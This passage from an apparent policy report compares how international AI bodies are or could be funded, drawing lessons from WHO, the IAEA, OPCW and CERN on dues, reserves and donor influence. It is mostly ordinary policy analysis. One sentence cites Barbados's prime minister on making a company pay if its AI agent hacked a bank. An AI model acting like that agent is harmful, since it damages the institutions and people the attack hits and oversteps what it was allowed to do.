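The treaty can remove some of the ways a state could turn an inspection dispute into a budget dispute. Members should approve the budget by majority vote, because a consensus rule would let an inspected state block it. States should still owe their full dues during a dispute, even if they have lost their vote for refusing inspectors. The chief inspector could serve a single long term, so that no inspected state could threaten to oppose their reappointment. The Independent Panel recommended a single seven-year term for WHO's director-general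 for the same reason, PBS reported.

None of this would stop a government determined not to pay. Members could discourage refusal by sharing confidential inspection reports only with states that are up to date with their dues. If the United States or China stopped paying, it would no longer receive reports on the other's laboratories. WHO has nothing comparable to withhold, since it wants every country to have its health information. The incentive would be weaker for a government that trusted its own spies to learn the same things.

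Each member could also pay a deposit when it joined. The United States owed WHO two years of dues by the end of its year's notice, so a one-year deposit would have been too small. In the AI body with a $100 million budget and dues based on both computing power and national income, the United States would pay $35 million a year and China about $24 million, so their two-year deposits would be $70 million and about $48 million. If one of them left over an inspection, its deposit would cover its share for two years while the other members decided whether to pay more. If both left, the body could still pay its inspectors for two years, but they would have few advanced models left to inspect.

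## How existing and planned international AI bodies are funded

Deposits and dues both require a treaty. Of the eight AI bodies and proposals in the table below, only the World AI Cooperation Organization has one, and China has not explained in its announcements who will fund the organization. The table is current as of late 2026.

| Body | Function | Legal basis | Source and amount of money | Largest payer | Term |
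|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | Reviews research on AI | UN resolution, 2025 | UN budget and gifts; no separate total announced | United States, which owes 22% of UN dues | Members serve three years |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Brings governments together to discuss AI | The same resolution | The same | The same | Meets yearly |
| Network of national AI institutes | Compares ways of testing models | Informal agreement | Each government pays for its own institute | None; no common budget | No end date |
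| International AI Safety Report | Reviews research on AI risks | Summit agreement, 2023 | British government; no separate total known | Britain | One edition at a time |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Promotes shared standards and access to AI | Treaty signed in July 2026 | No funding rule in the announcements | Probably China | Not announced |
| Current AI | Pays for public AI tools and data | Non-profit partnership | $400 million in initial commitments from governments, foundations and companies | Unclear | Five-year target |
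| Global Fund for AI | Would build AI capacity in poor countries | UN proposal | $3 billion target; no known pledges | None | Limited; two to four years for the first stage |
| AI Risk Management Framework | Would set common safety measures | Call for talks, November 2026 | Nothing proposed | None | None |

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly created both UN bodies by adopting *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы* (2025), a resolution that sets out their terms of reference.

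The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, a week before the AI summit in New Delhi, according to UN Geneva's *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*. The vote was 117 to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *Предварительный доклад Независимой международной научной группы по искусственному интеллекту* (2026), a preliminary report on AI's capabilities and risks, in July, five months after its members were appointed. It published a brief on helping countries build AI capacity in November. Curl expected an AI panel to need more than the climate panel's $10 million a year because it would report more often. The panel's first year supports at least his prediction about frequency.

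The Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva in July 2026, and the next is due in New York in 2027. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

No country joins either body separately or owes it dues. UN staff support both, so the cost falls on the UN's general budget and any earmarked government donations. The panel therefore does not have to raise its own income, but it depends on an organisation that is very short of cash. If the panel cost $10 million a year and the UN paid for all of it from dues, the American share would be $2.2 million. The $4.26 billion that the United States already owes the UN threatens the panel much more than losing that share would, because UN managers have to find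 savings, and a new body with few staff is easy to cut.

This arrangement better protects the panel's independence. No donor can end the panel by letting a grant lapse, and the American vote against the appointments did not stop them. A government that dislikes the findings would have to persuade a majority of the General Assembly to change the panel's mandate, or withhold money from the UN as a whole.

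### The national institutes and the safety report

In 2023 and 2024, several governments set up institutes to test advanced AI models. Nine countries and the European Union formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. By then, Britain's institute had become the AI Security Institute, and the American one had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

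The network has no treaty or common budget, and each member government pays its own staff. Members compare methods and have run joint tests, including tests of models in different languages. At the launch in 2024, governments and foundations promised more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, including $7.2 million over four years from South Korea and $3.8 million from the US Agency for International Development, which the Trump administration closed in 2025.

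Because the network collects no money, it cannot run out of funds, but it would lose a departing member's testers and access to companies. The members' resources are also poorly matched to where the industry is located. In 2024, the British institute's budget was about 13 times that of the American one, even though most of the leading companies are American. Each institute answers to its own government, which can change the institute's priorities without consulting the other members. The network therefore has none of the independence that an international evaluation body would need, although it does some of the same work.

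The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence on advanced AI. Governments agreed to it at the first AI summit, which Britain hosted in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to each of the full editions of January 2025 and February 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, so the British government probably bears most of the cost, though the government does not appear to publish a separate figure for the report.

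The United States did not back the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The report lost an important endorsement but no funding, because Britain was paying for it. A British withdrawal would be far more serious, though another government could probably afford to take over, since Curl's lowest estimate for a scientific panel is $5 million a year.

The report and the UN panel cover many of the same topics. This overlap offers some protection, although it looks wasteful. The two have different funders, so a cash crisis at the UN or a change in UK government policy would be unlikely to end both.

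### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Under the treaty, it will be an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, but the organisation is not part of the UN.

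RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), an account from a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists the organization's main tasks as aligning technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. The organization also aims to widen access to AI and promote safety, but none of these tasks involves inspecting laboratories.

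At the end of July, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica signed the agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (CCTV News, *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》*, 2026). By November, the organization had 38 founding members (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

China was the first to ratify, on 6 November. The decision by the Standing Committee of China's legislature, the National People's Congress, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), is a single sentence approving the treaty and does not reproduce its terms. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman was still talking about getting the organisation started. According to 曹 and 孙, he said China wanted it to focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries.

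The official announcements contain no budget, scale of dues, voting rule or withdrawal clause. They name China as the host but do not specify what it will provide beyond the location. A host usually supplies a building and some legal privileges, and may pay for much more. The United Arab Emirates won the headquarters of the International Renewable Energy Agency in 2009 partly by offering generous funding for the early years. That agency now has about 170 members, which pay dues based on the UN scale, so an organisation that starts out relying on its host's money can later be funded more broadly by its members.

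The World AI Cooperation Organization would find this difficult with its present members. The announcements name 18 of the 38, and these include neither the United States nor any member of the European Union. China's share of the UN scale is 20%, Russia's is about 2%, and no other country among the 18 reaches 1%. If the 18 divided a budget in proportion to these shares, China would pay about 85% of it.

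A ceiling like WHO's would not solve the problem. If China paid no more than 22%, the other 17 countries would have to cover 78% of the budget instead of 15%, about five times as much. Many of them are poor, and a few, such as Sudan, have lost their votes at WHO over unpaid dues. The remaining 20 members would reduce China's share somewhat, but several more large economies would have to join before dues could make the organisation independent of its host.

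This matters less for an organisation that trains officials and promotes open-source software than for one that judges companies. But if China's voluntary contributions paid for nearly all the projects, it could still decide which ones went ahead, whatever the voting rules.

### The Global Fund for AI

In September 2024, a UN advisory body on AI recommended a global fund to give every country enough skills, data, computing power and access to models to adapt AI to its own needs. The body found no existing global fund with the size and mandate to do this. The UN's own pooled funds had little expertise in AI, struggled to attract private money and could not always pay governments directly.

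Guterres turned the idea into a more detailed proposal in July 2025. The United Nations sorted countries into five tiers of AI development. Countries in the lowest tier, tier 0, have unreliable electricity and internet connections and few experts, and most of their governments have no AI strategy. Countries in tier 1 have begun to run small projects in fields such as health and farming, often on university computers. Those in tier 4 build their own advanced models.

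The proposal concentrates on the lowest tiers because private investors see little prospect of a return there. An initial $1 billion to $3 billion would help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 over two to four years. That is $250 million to $1.5 billion a year, mostly below Curl's range of $1 billion to $10 billion for benefit-sharing. The UN counts 92 member states as especially vulnerable because they are very poor, landlocked or small islands. If the fund divided its money equally among them, each would receive $11 million to $33 million in total. This might pay for training, a small national AI centre and some rented computing power, but not for a large data centre.

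Donors, UN agencies, representatives of the recipients and other groups would sit on a steering committee. Independent technical panels would assess each investment. An advisory group would give smaller donors and civil society a say, and the United Nations wants to prevent commercial interests from dominating it.

The proposed fund borrows much of its design from the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which the proposal uses as a case study. National committees would draw up plans, experts would review them, and the fund would pay countries as they reached agreed milestones. Progress would need to be checked independently, because governments could exaggerate it, as some did with the vaccination figures they reported to Gavi.

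The proposal is weaker on auditing. The case study praises the Global Fund's independent inspector general, but the list of features to copy does not include one. The fund would have independent evaluations and a public report each year, and its contributions and decisions would be visible, but its financial reports would show only overall spending. After the thefts from Global Fund grants, donors would probably want an AI fund to have an inspector with similar powers.

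The time limit is a larger departure from health practice. The fund would close once it had met its goals, whereas the Global Fund and Gavi have both lasted more than 20 years. A planned end could reassure donors who do not want another permanent commitment. But the United Nations acknowledges that AI skills will need constant updating and continuing investment. It expects countries that reach tier 1 to get development loans more easily, but loans, unlike grants, have to be repaid. A country could therefore lose its grant just as it started to depend on the services the grant had paid for.

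Gifts from governments and foundations would supply most of the fund's money. Guterres also suggested bonds, small donations from technology and cryptocurrency transactions, and loans from development banks alongside the fund's grants. Under another proposal, a creditor country would cancel part of a poor country's debt if the debtor spent an equal amount on AI. This could work if the debtor was going to repay the debt anyway, but if it was likely to default, the swap would commit it to spending money it might not have.

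Companies could also donate computing credits or training, or sell them at cost or at a discount, in exchange for access to new markets and skilled workers. This support could arrive sooner than cash, but a country that built its services on one company's donated credits would find it expensive to change supplier later.

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Guterres set the fund's target at $3 billion, the top of the earlier range. UN Geneva reported that he called this less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue. That is true of the largest companies, but it shows only that they could afford to contribute. No government, foundation or company appears to have pledged anything since. In November, a UN News report carried by allAfrica still described the fund as something Guterres "has proposed". He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide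 whether to keep asking for the money.

The fund also has competitors. In early 2025, an African summit resolved to create a $60 billion AI fund, and the European Union announced €200 billion of investment, mostly for use within the EU. The United Nations warned that the source of the money was unclear in several such announcements. Even if the African fund reached all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere could still be left out. Guterres therefore also proposed a forum where donors would share their funding plans every three months. The forum would cost far less than the fund and could begin without it, but it could not provide money to fill the gaps donors identified.

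### Current AI

Current AI has already raised money, unlike the Global Fund for AI. It started at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with $400 million in commitments and a target of $2.5 billion over five years. Its backers include the French government, the MacArthur and Ford foundations, and companies such as Google and Salesforce.

The initial commitments came to 16% of the target, which was still a better start than most of the UN's AI proposals have had. The partnership could begin with willing donors, without a treaty or a General Assembly vote. However, no one is obliged to contribute further, and governments that did not contribute have no formal say in what it does.

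Company money is less of a problem for Current AI than it would be for an evaluator, because Current AI funds public goods such as shared datasets and does not judge its donors' products. A donor might still prefer tools that run well on its own systems. A public breakdown of what each backer has paid, rather than promised, would make it easier to check whether such preferences influence what Current AI funds.

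### The Bridgetown call

On 23 November 2026, the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres closed it by calling on governments to start talks on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency rules, and "independent evaluation and oversight of advanced AI models". Countries would also get help implementing it.

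The call does not commit any government to take part, and its list of what the framework would include does not cover who would pay. This is understandable at such an early stage, but the listed tasks would vary widely in cost. Governments could agree on common testing methods for little more than the price of meetings. The cost of independent evaluation would fall within Curl's range of $50 million to $500 million a year for standards enforcement. Helping every country to apply the rules would require something like the Global Fund for AI, which has no donors yet.

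Some speakers came closer to saying who should pay. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that an AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in her country. She also wanted governments to be able to cut off a model in an emergency, and thought this should be a condition of buying it. President Emmanuel Macron of France said companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before entering a market. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed that document, according to allAfrica.

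Compensation for a hacked bank would go to the victim and arrive only after the damage, so it could not support a permanent staff of evaluators. Macron's condition is a more promising source of income, because governments could include a paid audit in it. Barbados is too small to impose such a condition alone, since a company could stop selling there. A company would find it harder to leave a group of larger markets.

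### Who could stop the money

If the United States stopped paying its UN dues, the UN would lose up to 22% of its dues income, and the scientific panel would have to compete with the UN's other work for what remained. The International AI Safety Report would lose nearly all its support if Britain withdrew. If China left the World AI Cooperation Organization, the organization might lose its headquarters, and it would lose most of its income if members had been paying by the UN scale.

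A single host government can get work started quickly. Britain had a secretariat working on the safety report within months of the 2023 summit, whereas the UN took almost two years after the summit to create its panel and another six months to appoint the members. But a host can withdraw its support between one edition or budget and the next, and no other government is obliged to replace it.

Voluntary contributions fund Current AI and are the main prospective source of money for the Global Fund for AI. Of the bodies in the table, only the UN panel and the Global Dialogue are known to draw on compulsory dues. They do so indirectly, through the UN, whose largest contributor is billions of dollars behind on its dues.

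The work most likely to offend a powerful government or company receives the least international funding. Experts can summarise research on a modest budget, and two groups already do so. Testing unreleased models is much more expensive, and depends on national institutes and on companies' willingness to give them access. The Bridgetown call would add independent oversight of this testing, but no government has yet offered to fund it.

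## Whether lessons from health apply to AI

The case for learning from health institutions is an argument from analogy, with three premises:

- Health and AI institutions both supply goods that cross borders.
- States are tempted to let others pay for such goods.
- The same governments would fund both kinds of institution.

If all three hold, a way of raising money that failed or succeeded in health should do the same in AI.

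### Do both supply goods that cross borders?

Economists call something a public good if nobody can stop others from benefiting from it and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give disease eradication as an international example. AI safety is much the same, because people everywhere benefit when a catastrophic accident becomes less likely, whether or not they paid to prevent it.

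A scientific panel's published reports and the protection that an inspector provides are public goods, because no country can be excluded from them and one country's use leaves no less for others. Computing power is not a public good, since a provider can refuse access and two laboratories cannot use the same chip at full capacity at once. Vaccine doses are scarce too, but vaccinating a child also protects people across the border. A national AI laboratory benefits its neighbours less, so donors have less self-interest in funding one.

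Blomquist and colleagues also point out that some safety work makes AI systems more capable. A government loses nothing when a rival eradicates polio, but it may not want to share a safety technique that would help the rival build a stronger model.

### Do states leave the bill to others?

Blomquist and colleagues expect governments and companies to spend too little on AI safety because each can benefit from what the others spend. They allow an exception for states that gain so much from a good that they will supply it whatever others do, which economists call a privileged group. Britain's £100 million institute may be an early example. The United States and China could also pay for their own testing, and would then need an international evaluator less.

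Free riding explains less of the funding record than the analogy suggests. The United States gave WHO more than any other country for decades, then left over a political dispute. *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* (Carlson and Tilemann, 2026) reports a similar problem at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), where Japan, South Korea and Australia pay in full and on time but the largest payers, the United States and China, pay late. Carlson and Tilemann call these delays "bullying behaviour". If free riding were the main cause, small members would be the most likely to skip their dues, because the agency would hardly miss the money. An AI institution should therefore worry more about its largest payers than about its smallest.

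### Would the same governments pay?

The governments that fund health institutions are also the most likely funders of AI institutions, but they pay in very different ways. In testimony to the US Congress, Schaefer (2026) gave the following totals for all UN organisations in 2024.

| Country | Dues | Voluntary contributions | Voluntary share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $3.2 billion | $11 billion | 77% |
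| China | $2.2 billion | $265 million | 11% |

The United States gave about 40 times as much as China in voluntary contributions, but its dues were less than 50% higher. An AI institution that depends on voluntary contributions would probably get little from China, unless China treats AI differently from health, as it might if it had founded the institution itself.

The American figures also come from a period that has ended. The United States is withdrawing from more than 30 UN bodies, according to Legis1. The Center for Global Development identified 74 international organisations that received core American funding in 2024, whereas the administration at first planned to fund only 31 in 2025. A new AI fund would start without the generous American support that the Global Fund and Gavi had when they began.

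Governments also treat organisations differently when deciding what to fund. For fiscal year 2025, the United States planned to pay all it still owed the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), but none of the $270 million it still owed the UN's regular budget. An AI inspector might therefore do better than WHO if American officials thought it made their country safer. But being seen as useful to national security does not reliably protect an organisation's funding. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) describes two weapons inspectorates that faced limits on American money although the State Department had said they directly advanced US national security.

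### The Oxford comparison of nine funds

Velasco and colleagues published the closest study in February 2026 at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They compared nine funds: Gavi, the Global Fund, a fund for women's and children's health, three environmental funds, a South African energy programme, an infrastructure facility and the UN Technology Bank. They used a "most-different systems" design, choosing cases with little in common and looking for features that recur. A feature that helps both a vaccine fund and a climate fund is more likely to help an AI fund than one that helps only one of them.

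They drew five principles from the comparison.

| Principle | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Governance | Independent review, with no contributor holding more than 20% of the votes |
| Predictable finance | Funding cycles of three to five years and reserves for 12 months of spending |
| Measurement | A few clear indicators, revised as evidence comes in |
| Local ownership | An investment plan that each country writes for itself |
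| Integrity | Up-to-date financial reports, random audits and protection for whistleblowers |

Velasco and colleagues call these principles untested hypotheses. Their study compared nine funds that were all still operating, so it cannot show whether funds that closed had the same features. The nine also have no common measure of success. The study links Gavi's shared governance to the $23 billion it raised, and a voting rule at the Global Environment Facility to 130 million hectares of protected land, but either result could have other causes.

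Experience in global health also gives reason to doubt the proposed figures. Each voting seat on the Global Fund's board carries 5% of the votes, well below the proposed limit, yet the United States supplies a third of the money. Gavi made promises to the US government when the United States had no seat on its board. Limiting a donor's votes reduces its control over board decisions, but the donor can still withhold its money.

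A 12-month reserve would give much better protection, but it would tie up a large share of a temporary fund. If the UN's proposed Global Fund for AI raised $3 billion and spent it over two to four years, a year's reserve would take between a quarter and a half of the total. Over a funding cycle of three to five years, a fixed budget for computing power would lose most of its value relative to the industry. Velasco and colleagues themselves warn against rigid long-term commitments.

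Income from a levy on AI would rise and fall with whatever the levy taxed. The Adaptation Fund, which helps poor countries cope with climate change, had this problem. It received 2% of the carbon credits issued under a UN scheme. When the carbon market declined, so did this income, and the fund had to rely more on pledges.

The study concerns data, algorithms and computing power in low- and lower-middle-income countries. It does not cover safety inspections, and some of its principles would do harm if applied to them. For example, a country should write its own plan for an AI grant, but it should not decide what inspectors look for in its laboratories.

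### How AI differs from health

The most serious difference between health and AI is the rivalry between the main funders. The United States and China argue about WHO, but neither is worse off when the other's children are healthy. In AI, each may see a limit on the other as a gain and a limit on itself as a loss. This could make both willing to pay for inspections, as rivals have done in arms control, but only while each believes the other is under equal scrutiny. A dispute over inspection findings would therefore threaten an AI safety institution's budget more than most disputes at WHO threaten its budget.

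Secrecy makes it harder to persuade governments to keep funding AI safety institutions. Gavi can publish vaccination rates and let donors check them against household surveys. An AI inspector might find a dangerous flaw in an unreleased model and have to keep the details secret, so the public would hear little about the inspector's most valuable work.

Results are hard to count even when they are public. The IAEA has about 800 inspectors and carries out almost 3,000 field checks a year, according to Carlson and Tilemann. These figures measure effort, but nobody can count the weapons that governments decided not to build because inspectors might find them. A body that inspects AI would have the same problem if it were paid by results, and paying it for each fault it found would encourage it to report trivial ones.

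AI safety also lacks identifiable beneficiaries. The Global Fund can introduce donors to people who are alive because of its medicines, but people who are spared an AI accident don't know it. Preparing for health emergencies has the same problem, and WHO's donors favoured work on particular diseases over it. Preparedness is a closer parallel to AI safety than vaccines or HIV treatment, so the success of appeals for those probably makes the funding prospects for AI safety look better than they are.

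The last difference is that a few companies hold the technology and much of the expertise. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). It took in the equivalent of WHO's two-year budget of $4.2 billion about every 23 days. Curl's highest estimate for standards enforcement, $500 million a year, is less than three days of that revenue.

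A company cannot freely spend all its revenue, and Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter. Large drug companies also earn far more than WHO. But health agencies can recruit from universities, hospitals and national regulators worldwide, whereas an agency inspecting AI companies would have to hire many of its experts from those companies or compete with their salaries.

### The nuclear inspectors

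The IAEA is a test case for whether WHO's problems with dues also occur outside health. Its regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, of which €171.4 million is for verification, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). The agency hopes to have €759 million in total, so dues would provide about 58% of its money, compared with less than 20% at WHO.

According to Carlson and Tilemann, the largest Western payers pressed for a freeze on the agency's dues, as they did at WHO, and gave voluntary money to the programmes they considered vital. For 2026, members again approved the same nominal amount as the year before. That decision and the matching one for 2027 removed €51 million from a plan that would only have kept up with inflation. A further €159.4 million of operational work in 2026, about 27% of the total, depends on voluntary contributions, which Carlson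 and Tilemann worry give donors too much influence over the agency's priorities.

Late payment has repeatedly left the IAEA short of cash. The agency described its 2023 shortage as far more acute than any before. Members paid up in 2024, but by November 2025 the agency was short of cash again, although every EU country had paid in full, according to the European Union's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business* (2025). In June 2026 it had enough money to operate only until mid-August. More than half of its members, including some of the largest payers, had not yet paid that year's dues, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

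Together, the United States and China owe 45% of the dues, enough to pay for more than five months of work each year. Members lose their votes only when they are more than two years behind. Carlson and Tilemann think this rule has deterred long defaults, but a government can cause a crisis long before the rule applies. In November 2025, the European Union said the shortage showed the importance of the agency's cash reserve, and that it was waiting for a proposal on the reserve from the director-general.

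An AI body could copy how the IAEA pays for inspections. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) splits dues into one part for inspection and another for everything else. Poorer members at first paid a reduced share of the inspection costs, and 32 mostly richer members made up the difference. The agency has been phasing out this relief since 2006, over as long as 25 years for some members. Aid to developing countries comes largely from a separate fund, for which members set a voluntary target of €98 million in 2025, according to the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Fund Allocation for 2025* (2024). A shortfall in voluntary contributions therefore does less damage to inspections.

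The IAEA is a weaker guide to inspecting the largest funders. The United States and China are recognised nuclear powers and accept its inspections only at sites they choose to offer. An AI inspector would spend much of its time in those two countries. The OPCW is a closer precedent because it inspected the destruction of America's chemical weapons, which finished in 2023.

The OPCW is also in financial trouble. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reports that it was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget in November, largely because the United States had not paid in full. Its director-general planned to pause operations in December, and work to destroy banned weapons in Syria might have to stop. The American government could easily afford the whole shortfall of about €21 million, so a lack of money cannot explain its failure to pay in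 full.

Money would not solve every problem these inspectors have. According to the IAEA (2026), Iran kept the agency out of its bombed nuclear sites for almost a year, even though a treaty gave the agency a right of access.

### CERN and the Greek debt

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, shows that dues can pay for expensive shared equipment. Its members owe about CHF 1.23 billion for 2026. Germany's share is 20.4% (CHF 251.9 million), France's is 13.0% and Greece's is 1.0% (CHF 12.4 million), according to CERN. Members have a strong reason to keep paying because their physicists use machines that no country could easily build alone.

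Greece's debt crisis shows what can happen when a member cannot pay. *Austerity may force Greece to reduce CERN funds* (Physics Today, 2012) describes how the government had to choose between paying its CERN dues, then €17 million a year, and making deeper cuts to 11 research centres at home. Curl writes that CERN "temporarily suspended" the Greek fees, and cites this as a model of flexibility.

The suspension did not cancel the debt. According to a presentation by Foudas (2023), Greece owed CHF 33.9 million by 2016, about three years of its dues. CERN's *Hundred and Eighty-First Session of Council* (2016) records that members gave Greece 15 years to repay. They also cut its dues by 15% for 2017–2019, on condition that it made up the difference later. Greece was still repaying in 2023. It had been in similar difficulty before. CERN's *Resolution on the Greek Contribution* (1993) mentions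 both reduced dues and an unpaid debt.

CERN kept Greece as a member and will probably get its money back. It could wait because Greece pays so little. The whole Greek debt was less than 3% of all members' dues for one year at today's level. A single missed payment by Germany would cost CERN more than seven times as much as that debt. An AI compute body could offer the same terms to a small member in a financial crisis, but not to the United States.

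Large payers also have more power over new equipment than over running costs. In 2024, Germany said it could not afford its expected €4–5 billion share of CERN's next collider, which would cost about €16 billion, according to Research Professional News' *After Germany lambasts plan from Europe's nuclear research organisation*. CERN can run its existing machines for many years while members argue about a new one. A compute body would have to buy new chips every few years and would face the same argument each time.

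CERN's founding treaty also rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. A compute body that gave university researchers access to ordinary models could accept similar terms. One that trained the most advanced models could not safely publish everything, and its members would have to trust one another with the results.

### What carries over to each kind of AI institution

| AI institution | Health lessons that carry over | Where health is a poor guide |
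|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Dependence on a few voluntary donors is risky | Pledging summits and grant conditions, which a small panel does not need |
| Evaluation and inspection body | Large members can withhold dues, and frozen dues increase reliance on gifts | Payment by results and appeals based on patients |
| Compute body | Pledges may arrive late or not at all | Budgets fixed for several years |
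| Capacity fund | Country ownership, independent checks on results and gradual co-financing | Donors' willingness to share what they pay for |

The lessons about dues are the most likely to apply to AI, because members froze or withheld dues at WHO, the IAEA and the OPCW, which do very different work. They matter most for an inspection body, which can least safely rely on voluntary contributions. Non-payment is not always permanent. In August 2026, the United States planned to pay $850 million of the roughly $5 billion it owed the UN, according to ABC News' *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (2026). Reserves help more when a member pays late than when it leaves for good.

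A scientific panel is cheap, but its funding can still be insecure. Berwyn (2026) writes in *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* that scientists working on the UN climate panel's next reports warned of a funding crunch in an open letter.

For a compute body, CERN is a better precedent than any health institution, although CERN has never had to keep pace with private companies that far outspend it.

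A capacity fund can learn the most from health because it would do nearly the same job as the Global Fund, paying for services in countries that cannot afford them. But donors to the Global Fund don't worry that recipients will use malaria drugs against them, while donors to an AI fund might worry about this with computing power and advanced models, and might offer only older or weaker versions.

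## Financing arrangements compared for four kinds of AI body

The best mix of income for an AI body depends on how much interruption its work can tolerate and whom it is likely to offend. For example, a scientific panel can publish a report a few months late, but an inspectorate cannot operate without its inspectors.

### The scientific panel

A scientific panel should draw its core budget from the dues of an existing organisation such as the UN, and use gifts only for extra reports. The panel is too small to need dues of its own. If it cost $10 million a year and used WHO's scale for dues, the countries that pay the minimum would owe $100 each, which might not cover the cost of collecting it.

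Much of the money would go to experts. Curl notes that climate scientists have called the IPCC's reliance on volunteers "intense, stressful, and unsustainable". Paying the UN panel's 40 members an illustrative $100,000 each would cost $4 million a year. A larger budget would not necessarily produce better reports because, as Curl points out, extra funding will not solve the problem if experts cannot predict what AI will be able to do.

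The main drawback of relying on the UN is its shortage of cash. The panel could lose staff because a government had not paid for peacekeeping. A two-year reserve would protect against this and would cost only $20 million. A foundation could give that in a single payment, so it would have nothing to withhold later. Harris and Deb (2024), in *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, report that foundations previously helped fund the UN's advisory body on AI, which could then start without waiting for governments' contributions.

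### The evaluation and inspection body

An evaluator needs capped dues that cover most of its budget, fixed audit fees that governments collect from companies, and a reserve. It should accept gifts only for work it could drop if the money stopped.

The states that matter most may never join an evaluator funded by dues because, as Curl argues, they and a few allies can set standards and control exports themselves. If they refuse to join, the evaluator cannot collect dues from them.

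That is a serious objection to having an international evaluator at all, but it is not a reason to prefer voluntary funding. A government that would not admit inspectors under a treaty would be unlikely to admit them just because funding was voluntary. If the United States and China did want each other inspected, they would have a reason to pay, and the dues would be tiny compared with what their companies spend on AI.

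Curl suggests that an AI body could deny model evaluations, emergency assistance or computing power to members in arrears. Losing these would probably matter more to a government than losing a vote. Refusing emergency help would be a mistake, though, because an AI accident in a country that owes money could harm other countries.

### The compute body

A body that only monitors computing power is a kind of inspectorate, and governments should fund it as one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips to check that members complied.

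A body that owns computers should use dues to pay for its staff and buildings, and its members should set the budget for chips each year. Even modest aims can require large sums. Curl cites an estimate of $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year, for America's National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing. A body that studied only the risks of AI could spend less, because testing and adjusting existing models takes far less computing power than training new ones.

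Curl also suggests setting each country's dues for joint research in proportion to the number of researchers it has in the project. Italians make up 16.1% of CERN's personnel and Germans 9.3%, so Italy would pay more than Germany. Germany, now the largest contributor at 20.4% of CERN's dues, would pay less than half its current share. But governments could lower their dues by discouraging their own scientists from applying, or, if they valued jobs more than savings, press the body to hire more of them. Curl would therefore cap each member's dues and require hiring on merit.

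A compute body can enforce payment more easily than an inspectorate. If it suspends computing time for a member in arrears, only that member's researchers suffer. If an inspectorate stopped visiting a country in arrears, everyone would be less safe.

Arguably, no mix of income would let such a body keep up with the companies, but this matters only if governments want it to train the most advanced models. They would then need to commit far more money than the health funds have ever raised.

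### The capacity fund

A capacity fund can rely on voluntary pledges, with recipient countries gradually paying more. Velasco and colleagues would also change the type of finance as a country progresses. Grants and cheap public loans would pay for training, basic research and the first infrastructure. Payments for results become practical once projects have clear milestones, and private investors can take a larger part once services earn revenue. A country without reliable electricity should build the power supply before or alongside its data centre.

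The UN Technology Bank, which supports science and technology in the least developed countries, shows the risks of voluntary funding. It has received about $40 million a year in voluntary contributions. Velasco and colleagues found that it relied too heavily on these contributions and that its payments to projects were inconsistent.

Dues would give a fund spending $1 billion a year steadier income, but governments are very unlikely to agree to dues on that scale. WHO's dues total $693 million for 2026, and its members argued for months over an increase of $115 million.

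The fund could instead protect recipients by promising them only money it already has. Suppose it receives $300 million a year and makes three-year grants. Each year it could sign new grants worth $100 million a year, so its spending would reach the full $300 million in the third year. Countries would wait longer for help, but if a donor broke a pledge, the fund would cut new grants rather than existing ones.

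The influence of donors and suppliers would need limits. Velasco and colleagues describe how indicators chosen by donors displaced local health targets in Liberia, and how drug companies' seats on Gavi's board kept price information hidden. For computing, they propose a 25% cap on vendors and contracts that let countries eventually own the chips they lease.

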